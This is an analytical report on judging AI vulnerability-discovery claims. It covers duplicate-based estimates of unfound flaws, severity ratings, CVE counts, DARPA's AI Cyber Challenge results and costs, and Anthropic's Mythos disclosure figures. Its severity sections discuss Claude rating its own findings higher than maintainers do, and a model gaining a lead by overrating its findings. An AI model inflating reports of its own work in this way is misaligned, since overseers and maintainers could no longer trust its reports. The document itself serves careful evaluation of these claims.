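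The meaning of "duplicate" needs checking. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses it for a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, but VulnCheck took more than 1,600 duplicate entries as a sign that outsiders had found the flaws first.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Researchers can also use the overlap between finders to estimate how many flaws remain. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and count the marked fish in the next catch.

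Suppose system A finds 60 real flaws in a program and system B finds 40, with 12 in common. If B's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws, then the share of them that A also found, 12/40 or 30%, estimates A's recall. A's 60 flaws are then about 30% of the total:

*N* ≈ 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two systems have found 88 different flaws between them (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves about 112 of the estimated 200 undiscovered. With an overlap this small, chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of roughly 140 to 340. Even so, comparing overlap is one of the few ways to estimate recall on real software.

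The estimate is very sensitive to the rule for deciding which findings are duplicates. With a stricter rule that counts only six of the 12 matches, the estimate doubles to 400, and with a looser rule that counts 24, it halves to 100. False positives also affect the estimate. If ten of the flaws that only B reported were not real, it should have been 60 × 30 / 12, or 150.

A deeper problem is that B's flaws are rarely a fair sample. Suppose the program really contains 440 flaws, 40 easy and 400 hard.

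| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| Found by A | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Found by B | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Expected overlap | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The totals are again 60, 40 and 12, so the formula gives 200, less than half the true number. Both systems find easy flaws far more often than hard ones, so their findings overlap more than two random samples would. This makes A's recall appear to be 30% when it is really 14%.

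Current models share such preferences. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on the same software and then looked at what other models found. The chance that another model found a given bug was 5% if no Luna run had found it and 87% if all nine had. Picking bugs at random within each type would have given a chance of 12% to 17%. In the test by Simecek and colleagues, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, mostly in JavaScript or PHP code. All ten missed 11 flaws, nine of which were in C. Comparing systems' findings cannot reveal flaws that all of them miss.

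Even a mild dependence between samples can make the method underestimate how many flaws remain. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulates three samples in which being caught in the first raises the chance of being caught in the second from 50% to 60%. Together the samples catch 87.5% of the population, but the method estimates 95.4%. With 1,000 flaws, it would estimate that about 42 remained when the real number was 125.

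More elaborate versions of the method allow for some of this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models in which bugs differ in how easy they are to find, finders differ in skill, or both. These models need more data. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. Four similar language models would probably still give too low a total because they share many blind spots. Their estimate is best treated as a rough minimum for the number of flaws, and the recall calculated from it as a rough maximum for each model. Tools that specialise in different kinds of flaw make the estimated total too high because their findings overlap very little.

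### Who rates severity

Claude, a reviewing firm and a maintainer can each rate the severity of a flaw that Anthropic reports. Claude does so before any person has reviewed the flaw, the firm during triage, and the maintainer usually in a published advisory.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a post by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity dated 8 September 2026, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers for the findings in Anthropic's public ledger that had both. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity did not give the sample size. The smallest sample that produces both percentages is 117 findings, of which Claude would have rated 107 high or critical and maintainers 60.

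Anthropic publishes a larger comparison between Claude and the reviewing firms, and its table allows the same calculation.

| Comparison | Date | Findings | Claude: high or critical | Other rater: high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and maintainers (Garrity) | 8 September 2026 | not given | 91.5% | 51.3% |
| Claude and reviewing firms (Anthropic) | 2 November 2026 | 1,868 | 76.6% | 75.5% |

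Claude and the firms gave the same rating in 88% of cases. They differed mainly at the top of the scale, where Claude rated 302 findings critical and the firms rated 189 critical. The firms agreed with 170 (56%) of Claude's critical ratings.

The 24-percentage-point gap between the shares of findings that firms and maintainers rated high or critical is not a reliable measure of how differently they would rate the same flaws. Claude's own share differs by 15 points between the two rows, so the samples contain different flaws. Maintainers also rated mostly flaws they thought worth an advisory. A clean comparison would require findings that Claude, the firms and the maintainers had all rated.

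Claude probably does overrate severity by maintainers' standards, but the reason is less clear. Anthropic says maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. It says the firms also consider this context and so tend to give lower ratings than Claude. But out of 1,868 findings, the firms rated only 19 fewer high or critical than Claude did, so either the context seldom matters at that threshold or the firms use less of it than maintainers do. If the firms saw Claude's ratings before giving their own, that could also have made their ratings closer to Claude's. Maintainers also have reasons to prefer low ratings.

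The ledger can't settle the matter because it gives only the final ratings. In an earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), Garrity objected that the ledger omits the metrics behind its CVSS scores. CVSS is the standard system for scoring a flaw from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account. Those metrics would let outsiders check whether Claude had misjudged who could reach the flaw or what harm it could do. When a maintainer disagrees with a rating, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy is generally to defer to the maintainer.

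Garrity suspected that a prompt written by a severity expert would do better, and some evidence supports this. Kim and colleagues gave their AI judge a fixed set of impact classes, and it matched the vendors' labels in 95% of queries about 30 public vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities dated from 2020 to 2026, so the model may have seen some of the labels in training.

Severity ratings can change which system looks stronger. In the same Windows tests, Grok 4.7 found 25 flaws and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19. DeepSeek's flaws had a higher estimated bounty value, $68,000 compared with $57,500, because a flaw that gives an attacker higher privileges is worth as much as 16 that only crash the machine. A model that consistently overrated the severity of its own findings could gain a similar lead without finding more flaws.

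### What a CVE certifies

A CVE number shows that an authorised body accepted that a report described a vulnerability. That body can be the software's maker, a general authority such as the research organisation MITRE, or a security firm such as VulnCheck, which also counts CVEs. The finder or the maintainer can request a number. A CVE number does not show that anyone could exploit the flaw in practice, that many people use the software, or that an AI system found the flaw without help. Somebody can dispute an entry later, and the assigning body can reject it.

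Schloegel and colleagues examined how meaningful CVE counts are in academic research on fuzzers. They reviewed 150 papers published between 2018 and 2023, 59 of which claimed a total of 662 CVEs. They then randomly selected 35 of the 59 and looked up all 339 CVEs those papers claimed.

| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and fixed or at least acknowledged | 145 | 43% |
| Reserved, with no public details | 88 | 26% |
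| Ignored by the maintainers | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid, including disputed and rejected entries | 37 | 11% |

Excluding the reserved entries, which outsiders could not check, raises the valid share to 58%. A report can still be correct if developers ignored it. Some of the ignored reports concerned projects that had been abandoned years earlier or had almost no users, and others concerned memory leaks in programs that run only briefly. Six of the 26 CVEs that MemLock's developers claimed referred to a single bug in a small JavaScript engine, whose maintainers never acknowledged it.

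Schloegel and colleagues blame pressure to show real-world impact, which they say led researchers to collect as many CVE numbers as possible. AI companies are under similar pressure, but the 43% should not be applied to their claims, because the companies work on different software and often have reports reviewed first. Researchers could also avoid the problem, since maintainers had fixed every CVE claimed in 18 of the 35 papers.

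A CVE count can also understate the number of vulnerabilities found. By 2 November, 629 of Anthropic's findings had been patched, but its findings, including unpatched ones, had 230 CVEs and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub in total. Some findings have both kinds of record, and at least four have two CVEs each. For others, the maintainers shipped a fix without publishing an advisory. A week later, after also searching public CVE records and changes to the Linux kernel, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs. That is nearly twice Anthropic's own figure, but neither figure is a count of the vulnerabilities Claude found.

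### The share that attackers use

Some critics prefer to count only the vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of vulnerabilities in general. In November, VulnCheck counted two exploited vulnerabilities among the 442 credited to Anthropic.

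These figures are reasonable evidence that published AI discoveries have not so far attracted an unusual number of attacks. But the 1.3% is based on only 14 cases, so the true share could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws, old or new, first seen in attacks during the half-year, divided by the number of CVEs published in that period. It fell partly because new CVEs grew by 45% over the previous half-year while newly exploited flaws grew by 10%. The 1.3% is the share of one group of flaws that attackers have exploited so far. Many of those flaws are probably recent, and attackers may yet use more of them. Among flaws that attackers did exploit, the median delay after publication was 80 days.

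The share is a much weaker measure of what models can do. Attackers choose flaws by how many valuable machines they expose, and a third of the flaws newly exploited in that half-year were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. A model could write a perfect exploit for an obscure library that attackers have little reason to target. The list of AI discoveries also includes only flaws that somebody disclosed and credited to AI. A gang that attacked with a zero-day found by a model would have no reason to reveal the model's role, so the flaw would probably not be counted as an AI discovery.

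## What the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge measured

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams had two years to build systems that could find and fix planted vulnerabilities without human help. Two figures from the competition became famous, 86% and $152. The first is the share of planted flaws found by seven systems combined. The second is not the cost of a fix, although it is often reported as one.

### The final round

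Seven of the 42 competing teams reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours from 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the results that August. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account, and draws on the organisers' database, the teams' code and discussions with the finalists. Members of the winning team and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest, helped write it. But several of its findings make the contest look easier than DARPA's announcements did, which adds to their credibility.

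The final had 48 scored challenges, each based on an open-source project such as curl or the network analyser Wireshark. Together they contained 63 known flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The organisers had written most of these by hand, but a few were real flaws found during preparation or earlier testing. In 16 challenges, systems had to search the whole project. In the other 32, they received a code change and had to find flaws it had introduced or exposed. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw and were used only to look for real ones.

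Each scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds test data into part of the software. A harness for Thumbline would pass the library a picture to see whether it crashes. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defined a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input passed through a harness crash the software. This definition is broader than most maintainers would accept, because it includes crashes that violate no security guarantee.

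Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The teams lost access to their systems when the round opened, and the systems could reach only the contest's servers, approved models and the files needed to build the software. The organisers therefore enforced the autonomy that XBOW and others had only described. But people had spent two years preparing the systems and had tested them in three practice rounds. In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), the winning team's leader recalled finding a serious fault in the team's system six hours before the deadline.

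### Points for proofs, patches and guesses

A system could score in four ways.

| Submission | Points | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1 to 2 | Crash the software reliably |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | Stop every known crash caused by the flaw and pass the functional tests |
| Report assessment | 0.5 to 1 | Judge correctly whether a supplied bug report was true |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | Link the proof, patch or report that concern the same flaw |

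A proof, patch or assessment earned full points if submitted at the start of a challenge and half if submitted at the deadline. Bundles had no separate time penalty, but a single wrong link made the bundle's points negative.

DARPA then multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy multiplier. If *r* is the share of a team's counted submissions that were correct, then:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

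At 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost about 6% of its points, and at 40% about 13%.

A system that immediately proves and patches the Thumbline overflow and bundles the two earns 2 points for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle, or 12 in total. If it also submits three useless patches, half of its six submissions are wrong and its score falls to 11.25. With nine useless patches it would lose 3.8 points, so large-scale guessing wasn't worthwhile.

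A team could raise its expected score by submitting a few guesses. For a team with three correct submissions, one wrong patch lowers the score by about 0.05 points, while a correct patch for a second flaw adds at least 3. A guess therefore helps if it has more than about a 1.5% chance of being right. A maintainer who had to read the patches would want a much higher chance.

The accuracy figures also depend on how DARPA treated duplicates. A repeated proof of the same flaw did not affect the score, but DARPA counted a redundant patch as inaccurate. A low patch accuracy can therefore mean that a system sent bad patches, several good patches for one flaw, or both.

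### Scores and breakdowns

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won by a wide margin. Its own report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), lists the distinct flaws each team proved. Zhang and colleagues give the patch and spending figures.

| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Patches counted | Patch accuracy | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
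| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 37 | 83.8% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 24 | 79.2% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 63 | 31.7% | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 60 | 23.3% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 4 | 75.0% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 3 | 33.3% | $7,800 |

The score is a poor guide to how well a system finds flaws. The team 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as Team Atlanta but scored about a quarter as many points, mostly because a fault in its software stopped it from submitting patches.

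Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score gap to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well early on and then nearly stopped scoring, probably because the compiled files for a Wireshark challenge took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduling machine ran out of memory, and after that the system produced only proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. Even Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents. These explanations are partly informed guesses, because the teams sent the organisers only some of their logs.

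Such failures matter to someone who wants to run the software soon. They are much weaker evidence about what the underlying AI could do, since an attacker whose disk fills up can buy a larger one and start again.

The accuracy multiplier, though lenient, also lowered Theori's score by 16.3 points. Without it, Theori would have finished about 7 points ahead of Trail of Bits and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. Most of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. Theori's 31.7% therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of its patches would have failed to fix anything.

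Teams could quote their accuracy on proofs alone or across all submissions. Trail of Bits (2025) reported accuracy above 90%, which is true of its proofs (90.3%) but not of its submissions overall (89.3%). The difference is trivial for Trail of Bits but large for Theori, which was right in 61.8% of its proofs and 44.4% of its submissions overall.

A more important mismatch is that the teams' totals include real flaws that nobody planted, while the percentages are calculated against planted flaws alone. Kim, Han and colleagues divide each team's total by 70, then the official number of planted flaws, which gives Fuzzing Brain 28 out of 70, or 40%. But according to FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*, six of those 28 were real flaws, so the team found 22 planted flaws, or 35% of the 63 that DARPA now counts. Team Atlanta's 43 also includes real flaws, since DARPA credited that team with finding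 the most of them, so it found less than 68% (43/63) of the planted flaws. The 86% in the headlines is what a user would get by running all seven systems and pooling their findings.

### What ordinary fuzzing could find

Fuzzers existed long before language models, so Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted flaws fuzzers could find without them. They ran many copies of a fuzzer in parallel on each harness that could reach a planted flaw, for up to six hours at a time. After three rounds, the fuzzers had found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%). The tests used 8,906 processor-hours, or about $450 at an assumed price of five cents an hour.

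The researchers made the fuzzer's task easier by giving it the right harnesses and not requiring it to manage many challenges at once. The organisers had also deliberately made some flaws easy to find, including most of those in Wireshark, the system software systemd and the network tool shadowsocks, to test patching and the handling of duplicates. Still, more than half of the planted flaws could be found without a language model, so the 86% figure greatly overstates what AI added.

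A better measure is how many flaws the seven systems found among those that fuzzing missed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the systems found 22 of the remaining 29, or 76%.

| | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing | Found only by the teams | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

DARPA's total of 54 flaws found implies that the seven teams together also found 32 of the 34 flaws the fuzzer could reach.

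Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the 22, because few teams had invested much in other improvements. The models were good at building inputs that random changes would almost never produce, such as a valid spreadsheet with a hostile link inside, or text that became dangerous only after the program had decoded it. But 15 of the 22 were in challenges that supplied the code change, which greatly narrowed the search. The figure is good evidence that AI could check new code for flaws in 2025, but weaker evidence that it could search a large project without hints.

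Individual systems missed easy flaws for mundane reasons. One flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second attempt. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs only once, got no crash and discarded a valid finding.

### Patches that pass every test

Zhang and colleagues tested which flaws were easy to fix by giving two reference tools a known proof of each flaw and the resulting crash report. The tools were a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system and an August 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Code. A patch passed the automatic checks if the software still compiled, the proof no longer crashed it, and the functional tests succeeded. Two experts then examined the patches that passed.

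| Tool | Flaws with a passing patch | Judged wrong by the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (37.7%) |
| Team Atlanta's simple agent | 57 | 26 (45.6%) |

The gap between the tools could easily be due to chance, but both error rates are high. Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks for 53 of the 63 flaws, but the experts accepted its patches for 33.

A wrong patch for Thumbline could reject every picture with more than 100 colours. The overflow would disappear, and any test that used simple pictures would still pass, but many users would lose their thumbnails. The experts found some errors of this kind. A patch to the image library libavif gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges. When a hostile file could send a program into an endless loop, the tools often set an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions and left the faulty logic in place. Other patches blocked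 one way to trigger a flaw but left another open, or introduced a new bug such as a memory leak.

DARPA's check was stricter than this automatic test. A patch had to stop the crashes triggered by every team's proofs and by the organisers' proofs. If one system had found a second route to the Thumbline overflow, a patch that blocked only the first would have failed, even if the team that wrote it had never seen the second. People also reviewed patches after the round. The official count of 43 patched flaws is therefore much better evidence than a vendor's statement that its patches pass the tests.

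Better engineering also reduced the error rate. Team Atlanta had about 16% of its patches rejected and Trail of Bits about 21%, while Shellphish had none of its 11 rejected. The more accurate systems tested patches against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program, or had a model criticise the result. Shellphish may also have avoided rejections by filtering strictly, which left it with far fewer patches than its rivals.

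### How the headline figures moved

At the award ceremony, programme manager Andrew Carney said 70 flaws had been planted (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). DARPA later changed the number to 63.

| Count | Award ceremony | DARPA's corrected page | Later counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) | |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) | |
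| Real flaws found | 18 | 18 | 25 or 27 |
| Real flaws patched | 11 | 11 | 12 |

The success rate thus rose by nine percentage points although no system had found anything more. An editor's note on the results page, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), attributes the change to "further review" without explaining why it was needed. The figure of 70 flaws announced at the ceremony covered 53 challenges, while Zhang and colleagues count 63 flaws in the 48 scored challenges. The other seven may have been in the five unscored challenges, which came without harnesses, but neither source confirms this. The figure of 70 still appeared in DARPA's podcast in late September.

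The corrected page also wrongly gives 68% as the share of "identified" vulnerabilities that teams patched. The 43 patched flaws were 68% of all 63 planted flaws, but about 80% of the 54 that teams found, assuming they had found every flaw they patched. In the 2024 semifinal, teams found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. The patch rate therefore rose from 25% to 68% of planted flaws, or from 68% to about 80% of found flaws. Anyone who takes DARPA's wording literally will think that AI systems went from fixing a quarter of the flaws they found to fixing two-thirds.

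Even the correct figures don't measure progress in AI alone. Only the seven best semifinalists reached the final, and they had another year to work on their systems. The rules also changed for the final to accept patches without a proof, whereas in the semifinal a team could patch only flaws it had itself proved.

Some press figures match neither version. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported that systems found 59% of the planted flaws and patched 43%. The teams patched 43 flaws, and the semifinal contained 59, so the percentages may be misread counts.

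The number of real flaws the systems found is less certain. DARPA announced 18, six in C code and 12 in Java, while disclosure to the projects was still under way. Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct flaws in ten projects and report that the systems patched 12 of those flaws. Helen Woeste reports 27 candidates in *Hack to the Future*. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the disclosures with the security firm Ada Logics. None of these sources explains why the three totals differ. Later testing may have confirmed more findings, or the people counting may have grouped related crashes differently.

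Ada Logics reproduced all 27, but not all were new vulnerabilities. Some fell outside the project's threat model. For example, Apache POI warns users to expect any type of exception (a Java error that can stop the program) when they open a document, so its maintainers don't treat such exceptions as security flaws. Google's public fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had already found one. The projects had fixed others before the reports arrived, probably because the teams had contributed harnesses that exposed the same bugs. Woeste does not say how many the maintainers accepted as new vulnerabilities, which is the figure a risk assessor would most want.

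### From $152 per success to $152 per fix

Sources gave the cost figure different meanings as it spread. Carney's slide gave about $152 per "task success", which could be a proof, a patch, a report assessment or a bundle. DARPA's results page and *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, a statement by co-sponsor ARPA-H, called it the average cost "per competition task". Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing Carney, described it as the average cost to find and patch a vulnerability.

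A correct verdict on someone else's bug report was worth at most one point, but it counted as a success, just as a working patch did. A team that proved, patched and bundled a single flaw had three successes. At $152 each, those would total $456.

Even the figure of $152 per success is hard to reproduce. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, so DARPA must have counted about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions that counted towards accuracy, including the wrong ones. Repeated proofs could explain much of the gap, since Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw. If DARPA counted those, the malfunction that produced them lowered the reported cost per success.

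The same spending gives very different prices, depending on what it is divided by.

| Unit | Number | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's "task success" | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Submission counted for accuracy | 590 | about $610 |
| One team's attempt at one scored challenge | 336 | about $1,070 |
| Distinct planted flaw found | 54 | about $6,600 |
| Distinct planted flaw patched | 43 | about $8,300 |

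The $6,600 figure overstates what a user would pay, because seven teams paid to find many of the same flaws. It also leaves out the real flaws, and adding the 25 that Zhang and colleagues count lowers the cost to about $4,500 per distinct flaw. A single user would run one system, and apart from Lacrosse, the teams each spent between about $900 and $2,700 per flaw they proved. Theori's cost was the lowest at $935, and Team Atlanta's was $2,400.

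These prices cover only computing during the final. They exclude two years of salaries, the $100,000 DARPA gave each team for cloud computing during development, and the work of checking and reporting the real flaws. DARPA compared its $152 figure with bug bounties, which it said range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a bounty normally pays for a newly discovered flaw in a working product, whereas most of the contest's successes involved flaws the organisers already knew about.

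### Planted flaws and real ones

Planted flaws made it possible to measure recall, but only on flaws that resemble them. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, examined the flaws planted in curl. Three were nearly identical mistakes in made-up network protocols, one of them named "totallyfineprotocl". In another, the code copied part of a website's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. Stenberg called the flaws "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools could find them, but added that other projects' flaws may have been harder.

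Zhang and colleagues, however, report that neither the fuzzer nor any of the seven systems triggered two of the six flaws in curl. An input had to still work after several steps of scrambling or encryption, and the language models made mistakes in handling those steps. A flaw can be obvious in the code and still be hard to trigger from outside. The contest gave no credit for flaws that a system noticed but could neither trigger nor patch, so its results may understate how many flaws the systems noticed.

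Stenberg had heard that the organisers planned to put old, publicly known flaws back into the code, and wondered why they had not done so for curl. Zhang and colleagues explain that using new flaws, modelled on old ones, prevented the AI models from recalling answers from their training data. But a model that has read curl's public code might notice a protocol simply because it is unfamiliar, and some planted back doors even contained the word "flag". The rules forbade teams to compare the code with the public version or to look for signs that the organisers had written it, but they could hardly stop a model from remembering what curl normally looks like.

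The harnesses gave competitors more help, because someone had already chosen which part of each program to test and written the code to reach it. An attacker or maintainer working on real software often has to do this first. The contest also left out most flaws that cause no crash or alarm in a testing tool, such as a website that shows one customer another's messages.

The systems also did not have to write exploits. Crashing Thumbline with a 300-colour picture would have earned full marks for a proof, even if nobody could have used the crash to take over a server. A risk assessor can therefore use the final as evidence about only one early part of an attack, not about breaking into a network or staying hidden there.

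Within those limits, the contest provided much better evidence than most product launches. The organisers chose the targets, set the budgets, judged the results and gave every team the same challenges. They also published failures, including that of a finalist that proved only one flaw. All seven teams released their code, so others can run the systems on new software.

Three teams have since reported results on real projects. FuzzingBrain lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 of the vulnerabilities and patched 36. According to Woeste, Team Atlanta found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed. Woeste also reports that 42-b3yond-6ug found 22, more than half of them in the Linux kernel and related components. These totals are strong evidence that the teams' methods work outside the contest, but like vendors' totals, they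 do not give a success rate.

### Models from early 2025

The systems used models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all released by mid-2025 and now several generations old. Trail of Bits avoided the most powerful reasoning models and still came second. The contest's successes are therefore best read as a minimum for what current systems could do on similar tasks.

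Failures in the competition are much weaker evidence about current models, which may be able to find the seven flaws that neither the teams nor the fuzzer could find. After the final, Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told Air & Space Forces Magazine that language models were much less skilled at writing exploits than at writing patches. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was producing working exploits for Firefox.

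The error rates of the two patching tools are also dated, since the simple agent used a Claude model from February 2025. Newer models probably write fewer wrong patches, but a higher pass rate on the same automated tests would not prove this, because the wrong patches passed those tests too.

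## Anthropic's Mythos claims checked against its disclosure records

DARPA could score its finalists because it knew which flaws it had planted, but nobody has a full list of the flaws in the open-source software that Anthropic searched with Mythos Preview, so outsiders have to judge the company's claims from its own counts and from what maintainers did with its reports. Anthropic has published those counts on a dashboard since May 2026, and readers have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

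### What the April announcement rested on

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing the model to the public, so that they could patch their software before attackers had a similar model. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that by October the company had merged the project into a wider programme with three levels of access. Anthropic also searched open-source software itself. At the launch it said it had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and was working on reporting them to maintainers.

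Most of these were still candidate findings, and their severity ratings came from the model. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. A reviewer who accepts a severity rating presumably also accepts that the flaw is real, so probably at least 89% of the flaws in those reports were real. But 198 reports, chosen with the most severe first, are limited evidence for a claim about thousands.

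The 89% figure did not resolve Schneier and Lie's objection that nobody outside Anthropic knew the model's false-alarm rate. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, they argued that this rate affects how dangerous the model is as well as how useful, because a model that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort them. They asked for independent audits and mandatory publication of aggregate results. Their essay also overstated Anthropic's claim. It described thousands of vulnerabilities "across every major operating system and browser", but as a reader pointed out in a comment, Anthropic had claimed thousands in total, with some in each major system and browser.

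VulnCheck searched the CVE catalogue in April and found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers and one that named Glasswing. These counts could not show whether Anthropic's claim was true, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and few CVEs should have been public by then either way. For the same reason, another of Schneier's readers was too quick to argue, ten days after the launch, that there was no evidence of the model's ability without many patched critical CVEs.

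By May, outside firms, and in some cases Anthropic's own researchers, had reviewed a larger sample of 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that 90.6% were real and that the reviewers confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. Precision remained high, but agreement on severity was far below April's 89%. Because the model had rated every finding high or critical, the reviewers could have agreed exactly with at most 62.4% of its ratings, or 69% if only real flaws count. The first 198 reports may have been unusually strong cases, or their ratings may have come from a later stage of the model's work.

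Anthropic projected that the open-source findings would include nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities if the same rates held for the unreviewed ones. By November, outside firms had judged 6,009 findings real. Anthropic's published severity comparison covers fewer than a third of those, and the firms rated 1,411 of the findings it covers high or critical. The April claim of "thousands" requires at least 2,000, or a third of the 6,009. The firms review serious findings first, so the claim was probably right by their ratings, but it is less certain by other people's. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that the model rated eight of the first 27 of these flaws to receive CVEs critical, and that only one kept that rating after maintainers and independent assessors scored them.

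### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The table compares Anthropic's dashboard figures for 2 November with those for 22 May. The May split between reviewed and unreviewed reports comes from an audit by VulnCheck's Garrity.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Share in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
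| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed findings |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 | 36.6% of reports |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 63.4% of reports |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

The candidate total includes findings from other Claude models, so it does not measure Mythos Preview alone. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, so the average was at most 23 candidates per project. Help Net Security wrote in its account of the May figures that Anthropic had pointed Mythos at 281 projects, which would mean about 82 candidates each, but 281 was the number of projects that had received reports.

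Nearly two-thirds of the reports went out without the firms' review, so the reported findings are not a subset of those the firms judged valid. Some maintainers had asked for everything Anthropic had. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 valid findings, or 31%, had reached maintainers as reviewed reports. Some of the other 4,147 repeat flaws already reported, and some may have gone directly to maintainers. But Anthropic acknowledges that it and the firms have confirmed many bugs that they have not had the capacity to report. An attacker with a comparable model could find those bugs while their maintainers are unaware of them.

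The 629 patches cover 1.7% of the 37,966 candidates, but this is a poor measure of the model because Anthropic had not yet reported 87% of the candidates to maintainers. The share of reported findings with a patch is more informative, and it doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November. Over the same period, the share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, which Anthropic links to the growing number of reports maintainers receive from all sources.

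Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts, but a slower one. The delay explains only part of the low count. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of them were probably duplicates, and maintainers may have decided not to fix others. Anthropic also misses some patches. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek in May, it said that it has to use Claude to search for fixes released without an advisory, and that Mythos Preview was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

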